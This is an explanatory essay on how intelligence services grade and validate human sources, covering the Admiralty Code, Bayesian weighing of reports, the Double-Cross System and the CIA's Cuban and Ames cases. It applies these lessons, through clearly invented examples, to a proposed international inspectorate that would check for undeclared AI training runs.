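# How intelligence services grade and validate human sources, and what an international AI inspectorate could use

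## What has to be judged when someone reports a secret

Human intelligence is information that a government service obtains from people, usually in confidence, rather than from intercepted messages, satellite images or published material. Those who must act on it can seldom check it firsthand, and the source may be lying, mistaken or working for the other side. Intelligence services have spent decades building routines to detect these problems. Many still use a code from the 1940s that grades the source with a letter and the report with a number, as in B2.

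### The people involved

A source is the person, or sometimes the document, that a report comes from. An informant is a source who reports secretly on other people. A defector has abandoned his own government or service for another, so his knowledge starts to go out of date the day he leaves. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing in an organisation he belongs or used to belong to, either publicly or through a protected channel.

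A volunteer, or "walk-in", offers information that nobody asked him for. The *Counterintelligence Glossary* (2014), a collection of definitions for American counterintelligence staff, includes remarks on both the value and the risk of such sources. William Hood, who wrote a history of an early CIA agent, recalled a saying that new officers learned: "It's the walk-in trade that keeps the shop open." Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA, wrote that the first thing to consider with any walk-in was provocation, the possibility that the other side might have sent him.

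The handler, whom American services call a case officer, is the intelligence or police officer who recruits, meets and directs a source. The analyst, who has to say what the report means, normally never meets the source and works from what the handler chooses to write down. The analyst is even further removed from a liaison source, whom another country's service runs and may refuse to let anyone else question. In a report on the public radio station WRVO (2012), a CIA veteran named Clement, who had overseen reforms of the agency's analysis, said he wanted to know how good the source was, whether the source had first-hand or second-hand access, and whether the agency had only recently begun paying the source.

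### Four questions about one report

When someone reports a secret, the recipient has to judge whether the source had access to what he describes, whether he is honest, whether a hostile service controls him, and whether the report is true. Validation, or vetting, means checking the source himself, including his identity, access, motives, record and freedom from hostile control.

A source's access depends on position and opportunity. The source may have attended the meeting, read the minutes, or heard about it from a colleague. A good position does not make a source truthful, but analysts often assume it does. *Assessing the Believability of Evidence* (2016), a chapter in a textbook on intelligence analysis, lists this among the basic errors in the field and states that a source's competence and credibility are entirely separate.

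David Schum of George Mason University and Jon Morris of the CIA proposed a set of questions about a source, which *Evaluating HUMINT Source Reliability* (2008) summarises. The questions are whether the source is qualified to provide the information, whether he believes what he is saying, whether he based that belief on the evidence he had, and how good that evidence was. Only the second concerns honesty. A technician who already suspects his employer may see crates of computer chips arrive at night and sincerely report a secret project, when the chips were spare parts.

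A source is under hostile control when the service he claims to be betraying is directing him. A double agent is in contact with two opposing services, only one of which knows about both contacts. Bona fides are evidence that a defector or volunteer is who he says he is and that the other side did not send him. Allen Dulles, another former CIA director, called it "no easy matter" to tell a genuine volunteer from a planted one. One reason is that a planted source can supply accurate information. The International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* calls this "chicken feed", meaning genuine but not seriously damaging intelligence that a service passes to its enemy through an agent to establish his bona fides.

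The truth of the report is a separate matter from all of this. Reliability, as intelligence services mostly use the word, belongs to the source and rests on his record, access and motive. Credibility belongs to the particular report and means how likely it is to be true, whoever supplied it. (Usage varies. The textbook chapter, for one, uses credibility for a quality of the witness.)

A reliable source can therefore be wrong, usually because he repeats in good faith something false that he has heard. As Clement put it, "Just because someone said something to a friend doesn't make it true." In *From Unreliable Sources*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker calculates the reliability of hearsay, treating reliability as the share of the original information that survives each retelling. If a source with a reliability of 0.9 repeats what he heard from someone with a reliability of 0.5, his report has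 a reliability of 0.45. An analyst who knows only the reliability of the last source will rate the report at 0.9, twice what it should be.

A source who is lying can also give accurate information. A double agent who passes on chicken feed, which is true but unimportant information, lies about himself but tells the truth about the subject. Tucker describes a case in which a mole asks a colleague to pose as a double agent and feed the enemy disinformation, but gives him true material to pass on. The colleague ends up informing the enemy while believing he is deceiving them.

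Both possibilities limit what a good record can prove. Tucker points out that an adversary who knows that analysts count past successes can send them many true reports of little value, followed by one harmful falsehood. There are also usually too few comparable reports to calculate a meaningful success rate, especially for rare, momentous claims.

### Weighing a report with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory that dates from the eighteenth century, gives a way of combining what an analyst thought beforehand with what a new report adds. The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, used the form that is easiest to work by hand:

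R = P × L

P is the odds that the claim is true before the report arrives, and R is the odds afterwards. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. L, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of receiving such a report if the claim is true divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. Zlotnick gives the example of foreign troops moving towards a border. If an analyst thinks this movement is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2 and the odds of war double. Evidence that is equally likely either way has an L of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic it is.

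An AI inspectorate is a proposed international body that would check whether states keep an agreement on AI, for instance by making sure that nobody secretly trains large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among the means of checking, so an inspectorate would face all four questions about human sources. It would have no agents of its own, and therefore no handlers to help answer them.

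Suppose an insider alleges an undeclared training run, meaning that a company or government is using thousands of AI chips for months to build a model it has not reported. The figures here are invented. Before the report, the inspectors put the probability of such a run at that site at 2%. If the run exists, there is a 60% chance that someone will make a report like this one, since insiders may stay silent. If it does not exist, the chance is 3%, because people misunderstand what they see, hold grudges and occasionally invent things. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 3%, which is 20. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 49 by 20 gives odds of 20 to 49, a probability of about 29%.

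Among 10,000 sites like this one, 200 would have a secret run, and 120 of those would produce a report. Of the 9,800 sites without a secret run, 294 would also produce a report. That makes 414 reports, of which 120, or 29%, would be true, a lower figure than many people expect. The starting estimate matters a great deal. If the inspectors had begun at 20% instead of 2%, the same report would have raised the probability to about 83%. Silence is also evidence, though weaker, and if nobody comes forward, the probability drops from 2% to about 0.8%.

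What happens next depends on where any further report comes from, and on whether somebody has a reason to plant one.

| What the inspectors receive | Probability of receiving it if the run exists | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One insider's report | 0.6 | 0.03 | 20 | about 29% |
| A second, independent report of equal strength | 0.6 | 0.03 | 20 | about 89% |
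| The first report again, by another route | the same | the same | 1 | still about 29% |
| One insider's report, where a rival plants stories | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | about 4% |

The last line shows how much damage a deceiver can do without ever being believed. If a rival state is manufacturing allegations, false reports become ten times as common, and a true report from an honest insider loses most of its force as evidence. At a likelihood ratio of 2, the inspectors would need six independent reports to push the probability of a real run above one half. Much of what a service does to validate a source is an effort to bring the chance of a false report back from 0.3 towards 0.03.

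Tucker goes further and concludes that a lone witness can never raise the probability of a claim above the witness's own reliability, which he equates with the probability of the testimony if the claim is true. The odds form does not support this, because the effect of a report depends on how much less likely it would be if the claim were false. If the inspectors had started at even odds, the insider's report would have brought them to 95%, although the probability of such a report if the claim were true was only 0.6.

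### Independent corroboration and circular reporting

The jump from 29% to 89% requires that the second source did not get the claim from the first. Such independent corroboration can make good evidence out of poor witnesses. Tucker imagines asking a source for a seven-digit number that the source says he cannot remember. When pressed, he blurts out a guess, which is worthless by itself. If a second person who has had no contact with him blurts out the same seven digits, the chance of a coincidence is one in ten million. Once the analyst has ruled out ordinary explanations, such as the number of a well-known taxi firm, the two must have drawn on something in common.

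Agreement is worth much less when people could easily have guessed the answer. If witnesses are guessing at random on a yes-or-no question, it takes seven of them before the chance that all say "yes" falls below 1%. This is why investigators press for detail. Detail from one uncorroborated person impresses people, but it has no such value, and an imaginative fabricator can supply any amount of it.

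Sources are independent if no content has passed between them, even if they know about each other. If an investigator tells a silent witness that his friend has already talked, but not what the friend said, the witness's statement can still count as independent. Tucker suggests checking whether the sources could have met or communicated, and notes that sources who are hostile to each other are more likely to be independent than friends are. Differences in wording and small contradictions can also point to separate origins, unless someone added them to create that impression.

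Two people who have never spoken may give the same false account because they want the same thing. The losing side in a civil war has good reason to tell a foreign power that its enemies are weak and that the foreign troops will be welcome. Maronite Christian sources gave the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, assurances of this kind before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982. Zlotnick's condition for multiplying likelihood ratios is that the items of evidence must be conditionally independent, meaning that the probability of the second, on either hypothesis, is the same whether or not the first has arrived. Shared motives break this condition, and so does a rival who controls both sources. In the inspectors' case, a rival who had planted one insider would quite likely plant another to support him, and the second report might then add almost nothing.

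Circular reporting happens when a single claim comes back by several routes and looks like several confirmations. The insider might speak to the inspectorate's hotline and also to a national intelligence service, which passes on the story without naming him. The inspectors would then have two reports from the same witness. If they multiplied the odds by 20 for each report, they would reach a probability of 89% when the evidence supported 29%.

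An internal CIA review of the intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 war found that some reports had described the same source in different ways, so an analyst could mistake one source for several and think he had corroboration. The New York Times reported this from an address by Jami Miscik, who then headed the agency's analysis. A source who claims to speak for a whole network creates a similar risk. Unless someone establishes that the network exists, the analyst may count everyone the source mentions as a separate witness. Tucker proposes tracing each report back to its origin, link by link, before counting it.

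Analysts have to estimate the 0.6 and the 0.03 themselves, because Bayes' rule does not supply them. Critics of the CIA's experiments objected that analysts would never agree on such figures and that people who think in words find them unnatural. Zlotnick replied that analysts disagree just as much when they write "probably", though the disagreement is harder to see, and that anyone who has accepted a bet has put a number on a belief.

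Zlotnick was more troubled that an analyst's opinion of a claim can affect his opinion of the source. An unlikely claim already has a low prior, so an analyst who also marks down the witness because the claim seems absurd counts the same doubt twice. His example is from 1962, when Cuban refugees claimed to have seen objects resembling medium-range missiles near Havana. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would not be foolish enough to ship missiles to Cuba had a ready reason to doubt the refugees, until photographs confirmed that the missiles were there.

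## The letter-and-number grade and the first army tests, 1940s to 1970s

During the Second World War the Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy, began marking reports with a letter for the source and a number for the information. To keep its sources hidden, the division forbade officers to discuss on paper what a source was or whether it was authentic, and told anyone in doubt to ask one of a few senior officers in person. Readers could tell from the letter how far to trust a source without learning who or what it was.

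The scheme, often called the Admiralty Code, spread well beyond the navy. *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* (Ringel, Baker and colleagues, 1969), a summary of work at a US Army laboratory, calls it the standard NATO scheme. According to Hanson (2015), in *The Admiralty Code*, many police departments and intelligence agencies now use it.

### The two scales

The US Army and NATO labels below come from *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975). The definitions condense a 2003 NATO standard.

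| Grade | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | Tried and trusted; users can depend on the source |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, with some doubt in particular cases |
| C | Fairly reliable | Occasionally used in the past; deserves some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Wrong more often than right in the past |
| E | Unreliable | Past record deserves no confidence |
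| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No past record |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | A different source has reported the same thing |
| 2 | Probably true | Independent confirmation is uncertain, but earlier reports make the claim likely |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation, but no conflict with what is known |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | Tends to conflict with what is known |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier information or conflicts with it markedly |
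| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing to compare the claim with |

The letter grades the source's reliability and the number grades the report's credibility, which the US Army called "accuracy". The Army's field manual treated reliability as an estimate of how often a source's reports turn out to be true. Under the manual, officers were to judge the two independently, so a report from a completely reliable source could receive a 5 and one from an unreliable source a 1.

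Grade 1 fits awkwardly with the other numbers because it means somebody confirmed the claim, while 2 to 5 describe how likely the claim is. Samet asks what an officer should do when a few sources confirm each other's reports of something highly improbable. Circular reporting causes a similar problem, since an officer who doesn't trace two reports to their common origin will wrongly grade both 1.

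An F means that the officer has no record by which to judge the source, and a 6 means that he has nothing to compare the claim with. The lowest ratings are E, which requires evidence against the source, and 5, which requires information that conflicts with the claim. Hanson therefore treats F6 evidence as "not yet on the scale".

### Grading three reports

Suppose an AI inspectorate used these grades and received three reports about one data centre. The reports are invented.

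The first comes from an engineer at the local power company, who says that the site's electricity use has doubled since March. The inspectors found eleven of his twelve earlier reports correct. The one mistake rules out an A, so he gets a B. Heat readings from a commercial satellite, which are independent of the engineer, show the same rise, so the claim itself gets a 1. The B1 grade covers only the electricity use, not any theory about what the electricity is for.

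A dealer in second-hand computer equipment sends the second report, saying that several thousand AI chips reached the site in April. All four of his earlier stories were false, which makes him an E. Shipping records show that crates of the right size and weight arrived that month, but not what was inside, so the claim is probable but unconfirmed and the grade is E2. In such a case, Hanson suggests looking closely at the source's motive. For the opposite combination, B5, where a normally reliable source says something very surprising, he advises keeping an open mind until more information arrives.

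The third report is an anonymous message from someone who claims to work at the site and says that the owner is secretly training a large model there. The inspectors have never heard from this person before, so the letter is F. They know nothing about what the chips are doing, so the number is 6. A careful, honest engineer who runs the machines would get the same F as a hoaxer who sent the same message. If the inspectors later learn that the owner has hired forty specialists in training large models, the number might improve to 3. The letter would not change until they had checked several reports from the same identifiable person, which an insider who writes once and anonymously doesn't provide.

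A reader also can't tell from an F6 grade how much the message should change his mind. The insider's report in the earlier Bayesian example made a secret run far more likely, but it could also have been graded F6.

A source can reasonably get a low grade and still give a true report. Hanson applies the code to the loss of the Australian cruiser HMAS Sydney in November 1941. None of its crew survived, so the only witnesses were captured sailors from the Kormoran, a German warship disguised as a merchant vessel. Interrogators had threatened some of them with war-crimes charges, which gave them a motive to lie, so Hanson thinks they might have rated a D or an E. Two of their main claims also seemed very unlikely. They said that the cruiser had come within about 1,000 yards of their ship, against its navy's procedures, and that it had sailed away burning and vanished without survivors, although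 it had not exploded. Several search parties distrusted the German captain's account so much that they looked for the wrecks far from the position he had given. Searchers found both ships in 2008, close to where he had said the battle took place.

Police forces have adopted shorter forms of the code. Europol, the European Union's police agency, uses a 4x4 system, with four grades for the source and four for the information. British police used 5x5x5, in which the last figure is the number of codes for who may see the report, and later moved to 3x5x2. The 3x5x2 form grades a source as reliable, untested or not reliable, so a new source is graded "untested". The police scales also distinguish what a source knows first-hand from what he has heard from others, which the naval scales do not.

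### The first tests in the field

The US Army began testing the grades in the 1960s, while developing a computer system for battlefield information that rejected any message without both ratings. In 1967 Meeland and Rhyne of the Stanford Research Institute measured how much confidence people placed in each combination of ratings relative to the others. An A source received as much confidence as C, D and E sources put together. People who collected, analysed and used intelligence agreed closely on these weights. But two people can agree that B2 is better than C3 without agreeing on how likely either report is to be true.

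In a 1968 study, Baker, McKendry and Mace examined all the messages that two divisions filed during seven days of a field exercise. Most of the intelligence messages were spot reports, short accounts of what soldiers had seen, usually from troops in contact with the enemy or from long-range patrols. Fewer than half of the reports carried the ratings. Officers without a standard form wrote on plain paper and left the ratings off.

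Of the reports with ratings, 87% had a letter and number at the same step on their scales (A1, B2, C3 and so on). Because 74% were graded B2, the grades would have done little to help a reader decide which reports to believe.

The officers were not necessarily careless. Samet points out that when an officer knows nothing else about a report, the source's reliability is the best available estimate of the report's accuracy, so a B leads to a 2. The exercise may also have contained few bad reports, since Ringel and colleagues remark that exercise scripts rarely included ambiguous or deliberately deceptive messages. The sources were mostly the army's own soldiers, whose loyalty was not in question. Even so, if an officer chose the 2 because the source was a B, a reader who treats the letter and the number as separate findings counts the same judgement twice.

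In a follow-up study, Baker and Mace compared grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the school's approved answers. The officers differed from the approved answer about 15% of the time on reliability and 49% on accuracy. The approved answer was what the instructors thought correct, so the study measured agreement with the school rather than success in spotting true reports. One likely reason officers disagreed more on accuracy is that it takes more work to grade. An officer can take the reliability letter from a source's record, but to choose the accuracy number he has to compare the claim with everything else he knows.

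The researchers also tried to make grading easier with a diagram that led the officer through yes-or-no questions. They produced one version from the field manual and another with suggestions from teachers at the Army's intelligence school in Oberammergau, Germany. Officers who used the diagrams were neither faster nor more accurate than those who did not. Ringel and colleagues concluded that intelligence officers had no time for such a scheme even with the steps laid out for them. They suspected that many officers formed a rough estimate of how likely a report was to be true, then lost information by converting that estimate to one of six categories.

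### Samet's experiment

Michael Samet of the Army Research Institute set out to measure what probability officers attached to each grade. His subjects were 37 Army captains near the end of a course for intelligence officers. He had excluded another 12 because some of their answers were incoherent. Twenty-one of the 37 had already used the grades, for between six months and four years. The captains did the main tasks twice, two weeks apart.

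In one task, each captain saw 100 pairs of reports. He had to imagine that the enemy would certainly attack one of two camps, and that the reports in each pair named different camps but otherwise differed only in their grades. In every pair, one report had the better letter and the other the better number, such as A3 against C1. The captains followed the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

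Samet then asked for the probability that a report with each combination of grades was true. The table gives the averages over both sessions. He left out F and 6 because no probability could be assigned to them.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
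| 5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

On average, a one-step drop in the number lowered the probability by 0.15, and a one-step drop in the letter lowered it by only 0.07. These figures are the captains' interpretations of the grades. Nobody checked how often real reports with these grades had been true.

The captains ranked the combinations in much the same order but disagreed widely about the probabilities. When they saw either "Fairly reliable" or "Possibly true" alone, their estimates ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. Each captain was fairly consistent from one session to the next, so most of the variation was between captains, and an officer who chose a grade carefully could still mislead his reader.

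Another task tested whether the captains treated the two scales as independent. They had to imagine that a computer fault had hidden one rating and estimate it from the other. Ten of the 37 treated the letter as no guide to the number, as the manual implied they should. The other 27 expected the two ratings to correspond, so that a C source would most often come with a 3. When asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

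The same task gives some evidence that officers read F as a bad mark. On average, the 27 who linked the scales put the chance that a report from an F source would be rated "improbable" at 0.21, more than twice the 0.09 they gave for "confirmed". If they had taken F to mean only that the source had no record, they would have had little reason to expect his reports to contradict the known facts. A reader may therefore mistake an anonymous insider's lack of a record for a bad one.

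More than four-fifths of the captains blamed any problems on the officers who used the scales, but Samet blamed the scales. He proposed replacing the two grades with a single number, the probability that the report was true. The officer would consider the source's record, any confirmation and the wider situation, and might write that the probability of an attack on a camp was 0.70. The Army would still keep each source's record, perhaps separately for different subjects, to help manage the collection of information. NATO analysts had argued in 1970 that numbers would work across languages and in computers. Samet warned that it would be hard to get officers to assign probabilities that matched reality, so that 70% of the reports marked 0.70 turned out to be true. Twenty-one of the 37 captains favoured a single scale.

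A single probability can hide how the weaknesses of two reports differ, as Samet's figures show. The captains gave both D1 and B2 an average probability of 0.81, so a reader who saw only that figure would not know which report to worry about. The D1 report depends almost entirely on its confirmation. If the second source turns out to have got the story from the first, little is left except the word of a D source. When the captains saw the letter without a number, they rated a D source at 0.36 and a B source at 0.73.

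Two further studies appear in the Army Research Institute's *Abstracts of ARI Research Publications, FY 1978* (1980). Miron, Patten and Halpin had 55 Army intelligence personnel, 21 of them trained, rate 40 reports on 50 different scales. The raters did not distinguish between accuracy and reliability. Their answers fell into three groups, which the researchers tentatively labelled accuracy, relevance and directness. Halpin, Moses and Johnson gave messages from the Battle of the Bulge, a German offensive of 1944, to 28 captains and messages from an imaginary conflict to another 28. Both groups judged the messages mainly by whether they were true and how relevant, important or threatening they were.

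Neither study found the division between source and information on which the code rests. The first recommended replacing the two scales once further work had shown that its three factors were stable. The Army kept the old scales, and its 2006 manual *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* has a "source and information reliability matrix" as an appendix. Since 2019, researchers have returned to the problem with new experiments and proposed replacements.

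## Double agents and the handler's stake in his source, 1940 to 1995

The letter in the Admiralty Code depends mostly on a source's record, and an enemy who controls the source can give him a good record. Britain did this on a large scale during the Second World War, when MI5, its security service, took over German agents in Britain and had them keep reporting to Germany in what became known as the Double-Cross System. Masterman, an Oxford historian who worked on it for four and a half years, described it in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972), which he wrote in 1945 as a secret official report. He maintained that for most of the war MI5 "actively ran and controlled" German espionage in Britain.

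### Building a false record

Before a double agent could be used for deception, he had to answer his German handler's questions for months or years, and most of the answers had to be true. The Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, a double cross, met every week from January 1941 to May 1945 to decide which facts the agents could give away. An agent whom the Germans had trained in aeronautics, for example, could not ignore their question about a certain aircraft without ruining his standing. Somebody who knew about aircraft therefore had to weigh the harm of a true answer against what the agent might achieve later. The harm was usually modest, and according to Masterman, MI5 firmly established many agents without giving away anything especially secret.

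The committee also compared the agents' reports with one another. The Germans would have become suspicious if the reports contradicted each other on facts that were easy to check, or if they looked too much alike. A German analyst could therefore have been wrong to take small differences as a sign that the sources were independent.

Pressing an agent for detail would not have helped much either. When a German handler asked for a report on factories in Wolverhampton, MI5 tried to send the agent there to look around as a real spy would. It knew from interrogating German spies how quickly questioning could expose an invented journey. A man might describe crossing a river by ferry at a place where there was a bridge.

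The most successful double agent was a Spaniard, Juan Pujol, whom the British called Garbo. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he approached the British three times in 1941 and they turned him away each time. He then offered himself to the Germans, who told him to go to London. He went to Lisbon instead and made up reports from a guidebook, reference works and magazines. He wrote in one report that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine, and his German handler noticed nothing odd. The British brought him to London in April 1942, where he and his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, went on to invent 27 sub-agents.

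Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of these imaginary agents reported that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The report was true and important. MI5 arranged for the letter to carry a postmark from before the landings but to arrive too late for the Germans to act on it. The Germans regretted the delay and called his latest reports "magnificent".

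### What a good record can prove

An invented example shows how little such a record may be worth. Suppose an insider at an AI company has sent an inspectorate twenty reports on small matters, all of them correct, and now reports that a large new building on the site is only a warehouse. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for predicting from past successes, estimates the chance that the new report is true by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then dividing the first by the second. It gives 21/22, or about 95%.

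But suppose there is also a 30% chance that the government under inspection controls the insider and is saving him for a lie about this building. The chance that the report is true is then 70% of 95%, or about 67%. Another twenty correct reports would raise the 95% to about 98%, but the 67% only to about 68%. These reports would not reduce the 30%, because a controlled source can supply small truths as readily as an honest one.

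A report that the government would not willingly have released, such as the address of a secret site, would reduce the suspicion that the government controlled the source. The inspectors would have to ask what the information was worth when it reached them. Garbo's letter about the convoy arrived too late to be useful to the Germans, but anyone who checked only the postmark would have thought it contained a secret the British would not willingly have released.

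### The D-Day deception

By the spring of 1944 the Allies could not hide that they would invade France somewhere between Cherbourg and Dunkirk. They tried to persuade the Germans that the main attack would come at the eastern end, in the Pas de Calais, and, once troops had landed in Normandy, that this was only the first attack. Masterman explains that German staff officers wanted facts from which they could draw their own conclusions, rather than gossip from ministers. The agents therefore reported the badges, movements and camps of army units. Together, these details implied a largely fictitious army group in south-east England.

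Many of the units the agents reported were real. When those units reached France, the Germans could confirm the agents' reports from prisoners, which made it easier to believe the same agents about units that did not exist.

MI5 arranged for Garbo to warn the Germans of the Normandy landings. He told them to listen for an urgent message at 3 a.m. on 6 June, the day of the invasion, but their radio operator was not on the air. The missed warning improved his reputation. On 9 June he reported that there had been 75 divisions in Britain on D-Day, when the real number was about 50, and that none of the army group in the south-east had gone to Normandy. He concluded that a second attack would follow in the Pas de Calais. Two days later Berlin told its Madrid office that everything Garbo's network had reported in the past week had been confirmed "without exception".

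Much of the apparent confirmation also came from the British. The Allies had backed up the agents' reports with dummy landing craft and fake radio traffic, so a German officer who checked these sources against each other was comparing parts of the same deception plan.

The deception's effect is harder to establish. MI5 says the Germans kept two armoured and nineteen infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais through July and August. Masterman gives a smaller figure of about seven divisions that might have gone to the Cherbourg area but stayed in the Pas de Calais for a fortnight after D-Day. His figure is probably closer to the true effect, because the Germans would have left some troops in the Pas de Calais anyway, and Hitler already thought it the most likely target. Masterman thought it pointless to try to separate the agents' contribution from that of the false radio traffic.

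### Why the German handlers did not doubt their agents

Any officer of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, could recruit and run an agent. His prestige, and presumably his income, depended on that agent's reputation. Masterman observed that whenever Berlin questioned an agent, the agent's own handler was always his chief defender. The Germans rarely took up promising candidates the British planted for them to find, but had an almost childlike faith in people they had discovered for themselves.

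Many handlers also had pleasant postings to protect. The official historian Michael Howard, quoted in Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, describes Abwehr officers in Lisbon, Madrid, Stockholm and Istanbul padding their expenses and trading currency on the side. They felt they were justifying their posts as long as they sent in some kind of information. Howard thought this explained how Garbo got away with his early inventions.

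The handler also controlled what his superiors knew. He often forwarded reports without examining them closely. Sometimes he didn't identify the source, since he might be running imaginary agents. An officer in Berlin seldom knew enough about a case to recognise a contradictory report.

MI5 once ran a double agent badly on purpose. It hoped the Germans would realise he was under British control, form a false idea of British methods and so trust the other agents more. The Germans went on believing in him despite his blatant blunders. A false prediction did not necessarily discredit an agent either. When agents reported preparations for an invasion of Norway that never came, the Germans could suppose that the Allies had dropped the plan, or that dummy landing craft had fooled an honest observer.

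In May 1944 the agent Bronx telegraphed her Lisbon bank for £50 for her dentist. In a code she had agreed with the Germans, this meant a landing in the Bay of Biscay in about a month. No such landing took place, but in March 1945 the Germans sent her a new version of the code and asked her where to expect the next attack.

Masterman's account comes from the winning side, and he warned that Britain had been extraordinarily lucky. Intercepted German messages showed MI5 which agents Berlin believed, and the Germans had no uncontrolled agents in Britain to check these agents against. The money the Germans sent for their agents in Britain, about £85,000 between 1940 and 1945, was another rough measure of trust.

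The British still worried about one test. Late in the war some Abwehr officers wanted to change sides, and a defector would name the German agents he knew of in Britain. If those agents then kept transmitting, the Germans could conclude that MI5 controlled them. One such officer, whom the British called Artist, knew enough to betray much of the system. In May 1944 the Germans lured him out of Portugal and took him to Germany. MI5 had to close one of its most important cases, but D-Day came before the Germans had worked out the rest. A genuine spy would probably have been caught after an officer who knew about him defected, so whether an agent stayed free would have been better evidence of whether he was genuine than any number of accurate reports.

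### The CIA's Cuban agents

On 6 June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer in Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and gave himself up to American diplomats. According to Anderson and Van Atta's *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*, he told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion was a double agent working for Fidel Castro. The columnists' sources in the agency believed him because he had supplied so many names and dates.

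Cuba gave Aspillaga some support. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim* reported that, from July 1987, Cuban television broadcast a series in which double agents appeared. But Castro's government had good reason to exaggerate its success, and a former American counterintelligence official told the *Miami Herald* that Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a senior intelligence officer and might be misleading his hosts.

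The size of the deception is uncertain. Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S* (2012) gives a figure of four dozen double agents over almost three decades, taken from a book by a veteran CIA analyst. The claim about "nearly every" spy comes from a defector, and neither comes from an official count. If the defector was even roughly right, agreement among the CIA's Cuban agents was worth little as evidence.

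### Soviet reports without a warning

Official investigators documented the CIA's Soviet case in more detail. Aldrich Ames, an officer in the Directorate of Operations, which recruits and runs the agency's agents, spied for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. He identified many agents to the Soviets, who executed a number of them. Deutch (1995), then director of the CIA, added in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* that Ames's betrayal had allowed Moscow to pass carefully chosen material to the United States through agents it controlled.

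The Soviets also sent new agents. One, Zhomov, made the CIA a false offer in 1987 and received an estimated $1 million from it. Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the agency, thinks Moscow sent Zhomov to protect Ames from discovery, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*.

The arrests gave the CIA reason to re-examine the agents who were still reporting. In October 1995 its inspector general found that it had done little to check whether they were telling the truth. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's summary of his findings, the agency had suspected some sources as early as 1986, and an inspector general's report in March 1991 had criticised the counterintelligence work of the division concerned. Yet the Directorate of Operations either failed to tell readers that reports might come from controlled sources or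 misinformed them about it. Tainted information reached President George H. W. Bush and President-elect Bill Clinton.

In December 1995 CIA director John Deutch said that a review of some 900 reports had found 95 that came from suspect sources and carried no adequate warning. Of these, 35 came from people the CIA believed were double agents and 60 from people it only suspected.

The agency's rules allowed officers to distribute such material if they made its questionable origin clear, The Spokesman-Review reported. This was a sensible rule, since double agents tell the truth much of the time, but a reader who does not know of the suspicion will give the report too much weight. Press accounts at the time suggested that mid-level officers kept sending the reports because they thought they had already screened out the disinformation.

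The damage to policy seems to have been limited. In preliminary studies, the State and Defense Departments found that the reports had played no significant role in any policy, doctrinal or budgetary decision, although both were judging their own decisions. Deutch said the effect on weapons programmes ranged from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin".

### The handler's bias and his knowledge

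Even an honest handler may overrate his own source, a tendency called handler bias. One cause is the way a service rewards its officers. Deutch promised to stop treating the number of recruitments as the main measure of success at the CIA. That measure rewards an officer as soon as he recruits an agent, long before anyone can tell whether the agent is genuine, and gives him little reason to reexamine the agent later. Counting reports has a similar effect, because a double agent can produce a steady supply with help from the service that controls him.

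A handler's attachment to his source is harder to remove. MI5 controlled all its agents centrally, yet Masterman admitted that its case officers could become obsessed with the importance of their cases, "for the best of motives". If the handler also controls the file, there may be nobody else who can correct him.

Handlers can reply that nobody else knows the source nearly as well. Masterman agreed. He wanted every agent to have a case officer who could say at once that the agent should be asking for money this week, because he had only £20 left three weeks ago. Garbo's file ran to more than fifty volumes, so an outsider would have trouble catching up. Handlers also don't always favour their own agents. In February 1944 Garbo's case officer advised against using him in the D-Day deception, in case Artist exposed him halfway through. The danger was real, because the Germans seized Artist less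 than three months after that advice, although the deception still succeeded.

Masterman's solution was to let the case officer supply the knowledge and the head of the section make the decisions. Deutch adopted a similar principle in 1995. Analysts and counterintelligence officers would join the handlers in validating a source from the start of a case. The CIA would judge its officers by the quality of the agents they recruited. The National Intelligence Council, which was outside the Directorate of Operations, would manage a new review of sensitive human reporting for the people who read it.

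Deutch also disciplined seven of the twelve officers the inspector general had named. Eleven of the twelve had already retired. He reprimanded the one still serving, banned two of the retired officers from working for the agency again, and reprimanded or warned four others.

His statement described plans, so it does not show that the new checks worked. The revived validation system also remained inside the Directorate of Operations, where the handlers worked. Reformers after 2004 pressed for separate staffs. But independent reviewers can make the opposite mistake and reject a genuine source, as the CIA's long dispute over the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko had already shown.

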